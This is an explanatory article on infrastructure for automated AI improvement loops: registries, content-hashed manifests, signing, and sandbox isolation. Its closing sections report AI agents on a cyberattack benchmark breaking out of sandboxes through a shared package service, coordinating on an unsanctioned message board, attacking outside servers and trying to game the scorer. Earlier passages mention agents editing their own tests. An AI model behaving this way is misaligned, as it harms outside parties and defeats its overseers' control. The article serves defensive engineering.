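# Operations infrastructure for AI systems that modify themselves

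## What an automated improvement loop is and what it needs

In an automated improvement loop, software repeatedly proposes changes to an AI system, tests them, records the results, releases or rejects each change, and monitors how the released ones behave. People write few or none of the changes. An AI agent usually proposes them. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line and a file editor. It often works on a system of its own kind, and sometimes on the code it runs on.

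Most of the infrastructure around such a loop is ordinary software, such as databases, test runners, job queues and deployment scripts. Software companies had nearly all of it before language models could write a working program. The difference now is that AI systems write the changes, and there are many more of them.

### The parts that can change

An AI system in daily use has many parts besides its model. The model's weights are the billions of numbers set by training. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions (engineers use the same word for the software that runs and scores a model in a test). Prompts are the standing instructions, in plain text. Tool definitions specify which functions the model may call and what inputs each one takes. Skills are stored bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The system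 also includes the training code and training data, which will produce the next weights, and the scheduler, which allocates computing time. An artifact is any stored part of the system that can change.

A test suite is also an artifact, a set of files on disk that an agent with write access can edit. The crudest form of gaming is for an agent to raise its score by making its own tests easier, without getting better at anything.

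Editing an agent's software and training a new model are very different operations, although people call both "self-improvement". An edit to a prompt or a tool takes minutes, and a reviewer can read it line by line and undo it by restoring the old file. Training runs an optimisation over large amounts of data, on many processors, for days or months, and produces numbers that nobody can read the way they read code. It may change any of the model's behaviours, so the old model's test results are weak evidence about the new one. Fine-tuning, a shorter training run on an existing model, costs less, but its results are just as hard to read. When an agent edits training code, a reviewer can read the edit, but its effect appears only in the finished successor, the new model meant to replace the one in use.

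### One turn of the cycle

In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent that customers use to repair and extend their software. The agent's prompts, tools, skills and harness code can change, but its model stays the same for now. The current version solves 200 of the company's 400 test tasks. Each week, other agents write 64 candidates, which are proposed versions not yet approved for use. One of the 64 goes through the following steps.

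1. Propose. An agent reads the logs of failed tasks, finds that the coding agent often loses its place in large files, and suggests a tool that looks up a function by name. For this it needs a registry, the authoritative record of every version of every artifact with its origin and status. It also needs a database of past experiments, or it will suggest what failed last month.
2. Build. A build service applies the change to a copy of the current version and gives the result its own identifier. The registry stores it with its lineage, the chain of parent versions, data and experiments from which it came.
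3. Isolate. The candidate starts up in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what running code can read, change or reach. Code that a machine wrote an hour ago can delete files or call outside services through plain error.
4. Test. A scheduler finds free machines, a test harness hands out the tasks, and a verifier (a program, a model or a person) rules on each result. A careful team also keeps back a held-out set, tasks that neither the candidate nor the process that produced it has seen.
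5. Record. The experiment database takes in the score, the version of every part involved, the cost and the transcripts, for failures as well as successes.
6. Decide. The candidate meets its gates, the checks it must pass before it can go further. One may demand a minimum gain, another a clean security scan, a third a person's signature.
7. Release. A deployment pipeline carries out the promotion, which moves the version to a stage with more users, access or authority. The first stage is often a canary: a small share of real traffic goes to the new version, and the team compares it with the old one.
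8. Watch. Running systems automatically send out telemetry, meaning logs, traces and measurements, and the team's monitors look there for errors, rising costs and odd behaviour.
9. Undo. If something goes wrong, a rollback puts an earlier stored version back into use. This works only if the registry kept everything that version needed, down to the tool definitions.

Training a new model follows the same outline on a larger scale. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it uses agents in its own research, lists the tasks as designing an improvement, writing evaluations, building infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrating the improvements that work into a core training run. A failure in any of these tasks can hold up the whole process.

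In the invented case, if every candidate attempts every task once, the loop produces 64 × 400 = 25,600 task transcripts a week. An engineer could read the 64 code changes in that time, but nobody is going to read all the transcripts, so the decision rests on the verifier and the database unless someone has set up a sampling scheme. Even the code changes can become too many to review. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up part of a process. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose writing code takes half of each cycle and agents do it ten times faster. The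 whole cycle then becomes only 1.8 times faster, which creates a temptation to cut back on review.

The loop also needs a plan for failures in its own infrastructure. If the sandbox monitor crashes at night, the tests can either continue unmonitored or halt. A fail-closed design halts them, but someone has to choose that design in advance because most job queues will keep running.

Engineers built most of these tools for slower work. *Continuous Delivery* (Jez Humble and David Farley, 2010) describes the deployment pipeline, which runs every change to a program through automated build and test stages to keep the program ready for release. Machine learning added a difficulty, because a system can get worse when its data shift, even if nobody changes the code. In 2017 a team at Google described TFX, a platform that combined data checks, training, evaluation and serving in one pipeline and held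 back each newly trained model until it passed validation. Model registries, such as the one in the open-source package MLflow, then gave teams a standard place to record each model's version, origin and stage. Practitioners call these tools and practices machine-learning operations, or MLOps. Their designers mostly assumed that a human would write the changes, make only a handful of them, and have no reason to work around the tests.

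### A small loop in full: the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents an improvement loop small enough to describe in full. The loop is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which rewrites its own code when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so the Darwin version tests each rewrite on a benchmark and judges it by the score.

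Each run began with a single coding agent, which consisted of a frozen model (one whose weights don't change during the run), a tool for shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring were more likely to be picked, but every agent always had some chance. The parent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed one new feature and wrote it into its own code, which made a new agent.

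The system tested new agents in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a set of real repair jobs from open-source Python projects, each agent first got ten tasks, enough to show whether it could still edit code at all. If it passed, it got 50 more. If it then scored above 40% and ranked among the archive's top two, the system extended the test to 200 tasks. The system discarded agents that had lost the ability to edit code and added all the others to the archive, including weak ones.

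The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best. The score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier. More likely, a good part of the seven-point gap arose because the best agent was chosen by its score on those same 50 tasks.

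The improvement carried over to a model and a benchmark that the search had not used. When both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The features it had gained were ordinary ones. It could view files by line, replace exact strings, and make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best.

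Keeping weak agents also helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, one bad edit made later progress harder. When they had the original agent make every edit, so that the editor never improved, gains tapered off early.

This loop covers the first six of the nine steps. It had sandboxes with time limits, and its archive served as both registry and lineage record and would have allowed a rollback. But the researchers never deployed a discovered agent in a real development environment, so they did not test release, monitoring or rollback under live traffic. The agents could not edit the model's weights or the rules for choosing parents. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly 40 candidates a week, so the 64 in the invented case is plausible.

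The scores are out of date because developers have long since replaced the models that produced them. Several systems followed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Live-SWE-Agent fits the cycle into a single session, so each change takes effect as soon as the agent makes it, without a prior check unless the operator adds one.

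In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents also could not change the hand-written step that turned test logs into an instruction for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable. It merged the agent that does the task and the agent that does the editing into one program, which can therefore rewrite its own method of improvement. On Polyglot, this did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also made progress on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the older system did poorly unless it was tailored by hand. The agents wrote themselves tools that included persistent memory and a record of past performance, in effect an experiment database. The model and the evaluation procedure stayed fixed, as did parent selection in the main experiments, and the researchers do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself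 up.

### How far the laboratories have automated their research

The large AI companies run a looser and far bigger version of these systems that still involves people. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that we should expect automation here because AI research consists largely of jobs like finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces, and much of this reduces to software engineering. Agents are already good at software engineering.

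OpenAI compares the working time of its agents and its people. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour day of human labour, whereas before June total agent runtime was below the human total. An agent can run for eight hours without doing anything useful, so the company's other figures show the division of labour better. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

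Anthropic instead measures who leads the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed publishing regular figures, including an index of how much AI research the AI itself performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic derived these shares from internal records such as Slack messages, so they describe how the company's work is organised, and Claude's share of the progress may differ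 from its share of the work.

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, estimated Anthropic's rate of progress from staff interviews and about eleven weeks of internal data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR judged the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought help from AI explained much of the change. It also warned that the speed-up might hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Those are the tasks on which an improvement loop can run unattended, so the finding may not extend to vaguer research work.

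Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

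That fits a broader finding in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The finding covers only disclosed systems, and *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Sarma and colleagues name three figures that no laboratory reports systematically: the share of research that AI has automated, the compute used for experiments directed by AI, and how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that an AI had. A company could work out the third only if its lineage records list who or what proposed each change.

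## Registering every part that can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive only had to store the agents' code, because the model never changed. A company's registry must cover every artifact and let engineers look up exactly what was running when a test passed or a customer complained.

A content hash is a safer identifier than a name, because a name like "coding-agent-v12" refers to whatever someone last stored under it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different number. Nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash identifies the exact contents of a file, and anyone who has the file can recompute the hash to check it.

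### A manifest for the coding agent

A manifest lists the hash of every part of one running system. The manifest is itself a file, so its own hash can identify the whole version. In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessadda-Vial (2026) calls such a list a release baseline and requires it to point only to revisions that cannot change.

Suppose the invented company runs its coding agent on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and a proposing agent has just added the tool that looks up functions by name. The registry entry might look like this, with each hash cut to four characters:

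```
MANIFEST (hashed; identity 7c1e)
weights            b83f   30 billion parameters, 4 bits each
tokenizer          77d0   splits text into units for the model
system prompt      41aa
tool definitions   e07c   includes the new find_function
skills             93d5
harness code       5f12
container image    c6b8   operating system files and libraries
reference data     08ef   search index of documentation
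starting memory    e3b0   empty
serving settings   6a77   randomness, length limits, routing
permissions        d914   edit the customer's code; no internet;
                          ask a person before deleting files

RECORD (can grow; not part of the identity)
parent             a952
author             proposing agent 5be1, run 8841
reason             agent loses its place in large files
build              how the build service made each file
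evidence           test run 5120, security scan 977
status             approved
undo               redeploy a952; no other steps
```

The entry has two parts because some fields can't be inside the hash. The status changes over time. A test result has to cite the version's identity, so the identity must exist before the test. The parent could go in either part. If it is left out of the hash, two agents that independently arrive at the same change get the same identity, and the loop doesn't test the change twice.

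The author field gives the proposing agent's hash, since that agent changes too. The undo field usually names the parent, but some changes have effects that restoring the parent doesn't reverse, such as a converted database or a new password. The entry must also list the steps that reverse those effects.

Suppose an agent changes one line of the system prompt, from "Read the whole file before editing" to "Find the function first, then read its callers". The prompt's hash changes from 41aa to f62d, which alters one row of the manifest and changes the manifest's hash from 7c1e to 19b4. The registry adds 19b4 as a new version, with 7c1e as its parent and no evidence yet. The other ten rows stay the same, so a reviewer comparing the two manifests can see that only the prompt differs. Storing everything by hash also saves space. The weights take up 15 GB (30 billion × 4 bits), so 64 complete copies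 a week would need 960 GB, but a store that files by hash keeps the weights once and adds a few kilobytes per candidate.

Deleting a space from the prompt would also create a new version, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which prompt edits are trivial enough to exempt.

A version must keep its identity when it moves from the test machines to the live service, even though the two have different network addresses and passwords. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) therefore decides in advance which fields must match and which may differ. A mismatch in the code, instructions, library versions, model or guardrail policy blocks the promotion. A mismatch in a field that is supposed to differ, such as the environment's label, only appears in the report. Without this division, a comparison either raises a false alarm at every promotion or compares nothing.

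The manifest should also show what the build installed. If the harness specifies "version 2 or later" of a library, the build may install 2.3 on Monday and 2.4 on Friday. The requested configuration shows only what someone intended, so the glossary in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) calls for recording both the requested and the resolved configuration for each trial.

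Engineers also have to decide where to keep the manifests. In the training pipeline that *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes, each of five stages, from training to benchmark evaluation, writes a manifest. The pipeline keeps one copy in a central registry and another beside the artifact, so the lineage is still available if the registry is down.

Most teams will have to build some of this themselves. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 software-delivery and AI platforms and found none that by default records a single content hash covering the model version, instructions, tools and runtime configuration. Of the 27 platforms for agents and model serving, 16 instead give most or all of that set a fixed version number. The survey's sole author used a language model for the grading, so some entries may be wrong, but a second grading pass, done without reference to the first, also found no platform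 that records such a hash by default.

### From draft to retired

Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, propose that the registry should control what happens to a version and not merely list it. Each version is in one of five states, and it can move only along these paths:

| From | To | What the move requires |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Approved | Passing scores on every gate, including correctness of at least 0.90, tool accuracy of at least 0.90 and harmful output below 5% |
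| Approved | Published | Passing scores over several rounds of evaluation, and a person's sign-off |
| Published | Deprecated | Falling scores, a newer version that passes, or an evaluation that is too old |
| Deprecated | Published | A new evaluation that passes every gate |
| Deprecated | Retired | The end of a grace period, with no users or traffic left |
| Published | Draft | A critical failure, such as a data breach |

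Status affects which agents get used in this design because agents find each other by searching the registry, which returns only published ones. A version that loses its published status stops getting new users even if nobody reads the notice. In the invented company, the deployment pipeline could likewise block anything in draft from starting.

Kang and Wang tried the scheme on six agents that answer personnel questions, with five prompts each in the first evaluation. They checked the rule about old evaluations by backdating timestamps, and they simulated the demotion. The trial shows that the mechanism runs, but gives little evidence of how well it would work under heavy use.

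The paper also contradicts itself in two places where an implementer needs a clear rule. It defines deprecated agents as visible to searches, with a warning, but its description of the search test excludes them. It also lists one agent as having passed with a correctness score of 0.80, although the gate was 0.90. In a live loop, an error like that would promote a failed candidate. The registry should compute the verdict from the stored scores and never accept a verdict from another program.

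An improvement loop needs a "rejected" state in addition to the states in Kang and Wang's design, where a new version that fails its gates remains a draft. The invented loop creates 64 candidates a week, or 3,328 a year, and most will fail. Marking these as rejected, with a reason, separates them from candidates still waiting for a test and lets proposing agents look up what went wrong. Those agents should have permission to create drafts but not to change a status.

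In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain that release management for an agent has to identify a recoverable baseline, which can include prompts, runtime images, tools, permissions and approval policies (the rules on which actions need a person's consent). Someone must also decide what evidence is enough to deploy that combination. The systems in the survey often do only one of these jobs. AgentRiskBOM compares the permissions, tools and approval policies of two versions, which helps a reviewer notice a change that gives the agent more authority, but it doesn't enforce the decision on whether to deploy it. SkillForge diagnoses failures, rewrites an agent's skill documents and saves the result as the next version. The new version doesn't have to pass a separate test first, so SkillForge can save a revision that makes the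 agent worse.

*Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent system for finding the causes of infrastructure failures, makes the same distinction for its registry of skills, workflows and tools. Registration establishes an item's identity and review history, but not that the item is correct or that an agent may use it.

### What a signature proves

A hash shows whether a file has changed, but not who released it. The build service therefore signs the manifest's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this content. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, maintains a tool and a file format for signing models of any type and size. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used the format since March 2025 for all its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

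A signature helps only if someone checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), publishers have begun to sign models, but enforcing the check when a server downloads one is still manual. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a stricter check for prompts and agent definitions, in which the installer recomputes each file's hash and stops if it doesn't match. The same fail-closed check could run every time a version starts.

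The "build" row of the sample entry should hold a provenance record, which describes how a file was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the record's contents under SLSA, a widely used framework for software supply chains: the identity of the builder, the build instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of everything the build used. If this record is also signed, an engineer can trace a file to a particular build and see whether anyone has altered the file since.

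None of this shows that a version behaves well. A build service will sign a version that deletes customers' files just as it signs any other, and anyone who steals its key can sign anything. If agents can submit changes to the service, its signature shows only that a change went through the build.

Many users also run a different file from the one the developer signed. They run a quantized model, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory, often by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded the full build environment, and the file format has no field for it. A signature on the quantized file wouldn't prove that it came from the signed weights, because a dishonest third party could validly sign a tampered file. The reliable check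 is to repeat the rounding from the signed weights and compare the result with the quantized file.

### How the entry and the running system come apart

If the company rented its model from a provider, the weights row could hold only a name. Some of these are floating names, which stay the same when the provider changes the model behind them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found from DeepSeek's release notes that the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine providers in the study, only two published a central list showing which dated version each floating name currently refers to. A jump in scores or a change in style with no change in the manifest is a sign that the model has changed. A team can ask for a dated version where one exists and send it a fixed set of prompts every day to catch changes. It still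 has to trust the provider about what is running, because none of the nine let an outsider verify that the model it served was the one in its safety report. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old ones available, so the obstacle isn't technical.

An empty identity field can be as harmful as a floating name. Azarang describes a pipeline that approved a release based on fourteen evidence records, all with the version's identity left blank. The only remaining identifier named a slot in the running system, and it was the same for two different releases. The pipeline's checks didn't catch this. A registry can prevent it by rejecting any test result that doesn't cite a manifest hash.

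Agent memory is harder to register because the agent changes it while working. The coding agent may start with an empty memory and have 300 notes a month later, some of them wrong, while its manifest stays the same. If a fresh copy of the version behaves differently from the one in service, memory is a likely cause. Quessadda-Vial keeps configuration apart from runtime state and links each run to the exact revisions it started from. For an agent with lasting memory, the company would also need to save dated snapshots of the notes and hash them. A cache that stores answers by question alone can also keep giving customers the old version's answers after an update. Adding the manifest hash to the cache's lookup key fixes this.

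Operators can also change the serving settings without creating a new version. Azarang notes that on Vercel, a hosting platform, a team-wide routing rule can change which model answers while the deployment keeps its supposedly fixed identity. Number precision can also differ. Abraham and Bucknall found the same open model on two hosts, only one of which disclosed the precision it used. Engineers may first notice such a change when cost, speed or answer length shifts on a day with no release. The manifest should include these settings, and the service should read them only from there.

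The most damaging failure is to fine-tune a model and save the result over the only copy of the old weights. The registry may still list the parent model, but the file at that address no longer matches its hash or no longer exists, so a rollback is impossible. Quessadda-Vial's rule is that every modification creates a new revision and preserves the earlier ones. Storage that blocks overwrites can enforce this. *RoboLineage* (2026), which tracks data and models for robots, records which artifact each replacement supersedes and why, even when the reason is a failed training run. Storage fills up, so a clean-up job will have to delete old files. It should first check that no version the company may want to restore depends on them.

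### Rebuilding a version from its entry

An auditor can test the registry by rebuilding one deployed version from its entry. On a clean machine that can access only the artifact store, the auditor recomputes every hash and assembles the system without help from its engineers. Any question the auditor has to ask points to a missing field. The auditor uses the stored weights instead of repeating the training, which would be very expensive and probably wouldn't give identical weights.

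The auditor then compares the rebuilt system with the live one, memory and caches included. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the comparison needs a baseline. Suppose the auditor runs the live coding agent twice on the 400 test tasks, and 30 tasks change between solved and unsolved. If the rebuilt agent also differs from the live one on about 30 tasks, the entry is probably complete. If it differs on 90, something is missing, even if each agent solves 212 tasks, because gains and losses can cancel out. If every hash matches but the behaviour still differs, the cause lies outside the manifest, so the auditor checks memory, caches and routing.

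Liu and Tsai carried out the file-building half of such a test on eight quantized files from four public collections. Using only the details on the publisher's description pages, they could rebuild one file exactly. They then supplied two missing details: the precision the publisher had chosen for each block of weights, and a compiler setting that decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With both, seven files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five on another. The eighth came from an older release of the quantizing software, which adapts to the machine that compiles it, and they never found the publisher's exact set-up.

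They also tried to recompute a calibration file, a set of statistics that guides the rounding, from the same text that the publisher had used. None of its 186 entries matched the original, and using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A registry therefore has to store the file itself, under its hash, and not just the instructions for making it. Even an exact rebuild can't reveal a flaw in its inputs. Liu and Tsai point out that if someone has tampered with the original weights, rounding them correctly reproduces the tampered model exactly.

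## Running candidates in a sandbox

The sample registry entry lists "no internet" among the coding agent's permissions, but the sandbox has to enforce this, because the entry itself can't stop a program from opening a connection. The sandbox also has to work when the candidate's code is faulty or behaves unexpectedly, since the team runs the test partly to find out whether it does.

### What to limit

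A candidate at the invented company needs only a few things to attempt one repair task. The sandbox should block everything else.

| Limit on | What the coding agent needs | What can happen without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Its own project folder, plus libraries that it can read but not change | It edits the tests or finds the answers |
| Processes | A fixed share of processor time and memory, and a deadline | An endless loop slows down every other candidate |
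| Credentials | One key for its own model calls | A key left in a settings file opens the registry |
| Network | The model and the package store | A test script emails real customers |
| Shared services | Permission to read packages | It alters a package that other candidates will install |
| Contact between tasks | None | Candidates exchange answers |

The last limit protects the measurement as well as the machines, because if candidates can exchange answers, the company can't tell which of the 64 solved a task.

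A sandbox has to contain more than errors, because newer agents also try to get around its restrictions. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, while a new one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. It is therefore worth closing even the gaps that an agent would never hit by accident.

### Four layers of isolation

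Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start processes and use the network. A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine, and it shares the kernel with every other container on that machine. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. Linux has more than 300 of these, and a serious flaw in how the kernel handles one of them can give code in a container control of the whole machine. Operators can block the calls that a job doesn't need, but research code tends to need many different calls.

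A user-space kernel is a second, smaller kernel that sits between the sandboxed code and the real kernel. The best-known example is gVisor, which Google released in 2018. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a narrow set of calls to the real kernel, so sandboxed code has to compromise gVisor before it can attack the real kernel.

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, offers far fewer operations than a kernel, so an attacker has fewer to exploit.

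A network perimeter surrounds the cluster, the group of connected machines on which the jobs run. Its firewalls drop all traffic in or out that the operators haven't allowed. The perimeter can protect outsiders even after every sandbox inside has failed, but it doesn't isolate candidates in the same cluster from each other.

| Layer | Strength against hostile code | Start-up time per task | Cost while running |
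|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Weakest, because one kernel flaw can be enough | Well under a second | Almost none |
| User-space kernel | Stronger | Well under a second | Small for pure calculation, large for code that opens many files |
| Virtual machine | Usually the strongest on a single machine | From an eighth of a second to about a minute | Extra memory for a second kernel |
| Cluster perimeter | Strong against contact with outsiders, none between jobs | None | Little computing, but a lot of staff time spent on exceptions |

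Virtual machines start fastest on Amazon's Firecracker, which is software for running very small ones. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reports that one starts in about 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MB of memory overhead. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and that opening some files took 216 times as long. Google has since rewritten gVisor's file handling, so a team should time its own jobs before deciding.

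The invented loop makes 25,600 task attempts a week. Starting a fresh virtual machine for every attempt takes 53 minutes of machine time with a small virtual machine that starts in 125 milliseconds, and 213 hours with a full-sized one that needs 30 seconds. Reusing one sandbox for several tasks would save most of that time, but files left over from one task could affect the next. A fresh small virtual machine for each attempt is probably the better choice here. Training experiments are harder to place because they need graphics processors. An operator can assign a whole processor to one virtual machine, but unless the processor supports partitioning, a small experiment then occupies hardware that several containers could have shared.

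Teams can stack these layers, for example by running a container inside a virtual machine behind a perimeter. Stacking helps only when the layers fail independently. If the sandbox holds a key for changing the firewall's rules, anyone who steals the key can get through the perimeter too.

### Packages, datasets and other models

Research code is hard to isolate because it depends on software, data and models that other people have made. A repair task may need forty software libraries. A training experiment may need a dataset, an existing model to start from and a second model to grade the results. These needs also keep changing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the company's training environments. Each of them has a reason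 to request further exceptions to the isolation rules.

A team can supply packages to a sandbox in three ways. It can build them into the container image, which needs no connection but requires a rebuild whenever a task needs something new. It can keep an offline mirror, a local copy of a public package collection that sandboxes can read but not change. Or it can run a proxy, an internal service that fetches packages from the internet when a sandbox requests them. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that ChatGPT's sandbox used the third method, blocking general internet access from code but letting package installers fetch what they needed through curated internal proxies.

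A proxy is the most convenient option because any package on its approved list is available at once. It is also the riskiest because it needs an internet connection and takes requests from untrusted code. A mirror doesn't need that connection. The team updates it on a schedule from a separate machine that no candidate can reach.

Datasets can come as read-only copies in the same way. To call other models, the sandbox needs a connection to a gateway that accepts only model requests and checks a key issued for that task. The models should run inside the perimeter, because otherwise the gateway becomes another route out.

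When a library is missing from the offline mirror, a candidate that needs it fails the task, and the database records the failure as the candidate's fault. This problem shows up as the same installation error across many unrelated candidates. The scheduler should mark these attempts as void, and someone should add the library before the tests run again. Adding a library should be quick, because researchers will look for a way around the mirror if it takes a week.

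### The Hugging Face incident

An internal package service was the weak point in the best-documented sandbox failure so far, which OpenAI recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including a research model it didn't intend to release, could carry out cyberattacks. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the models with weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have, to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes with no internet access and no permission to contact one another.

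The sandboxes could still reach the package service, which many of them shared and which had an internet connection for downloading packages. Agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet and contact other agents, both of which the sandboxes should have prevented. Over the following days, they ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

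Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

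Weeks earlier, in late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 4 heavy agent activity knocked out the package service. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the people leading that response didn't know that agents had been using it to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own technical review, that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Before restarting an overloaded package service, someone needs to check which sandboxes sent the traffic and what they stored there, even if the overload looks like a capacity problem.

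The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, and that stealing answer keys mattered less. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for information about it. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer made no such check.

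The METR reading fits the order of events better, since agents that already had their flags had little use for a list of them. But it rests mostly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully show why they acted. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the earlier incidents in training were outside the investigation's scope. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. But if Wijk and colleagues are right, putting the answer keys out of reach wouldn't have been enough, because the agents were also after anything that might reveal how the scorer worked.

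Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A team can reduce the pressure from such tasks with little effort by removing broken tasks and letting an agent report, without losing credit, that a task looks impossible.

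The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A team that removes these protections to measure a model's full ability relies much more on the sandbox and should strengthen it first.

Rivals of OpenAI, including Anthropic, have also disclosed in recent months that their models attacked outside websites and systems or took unsanctioned actions on them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

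### What OpenAI rebuilt

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed its workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, the permissions an account holds even when it isn't using them. It also redesigned the network so that a single compromised job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

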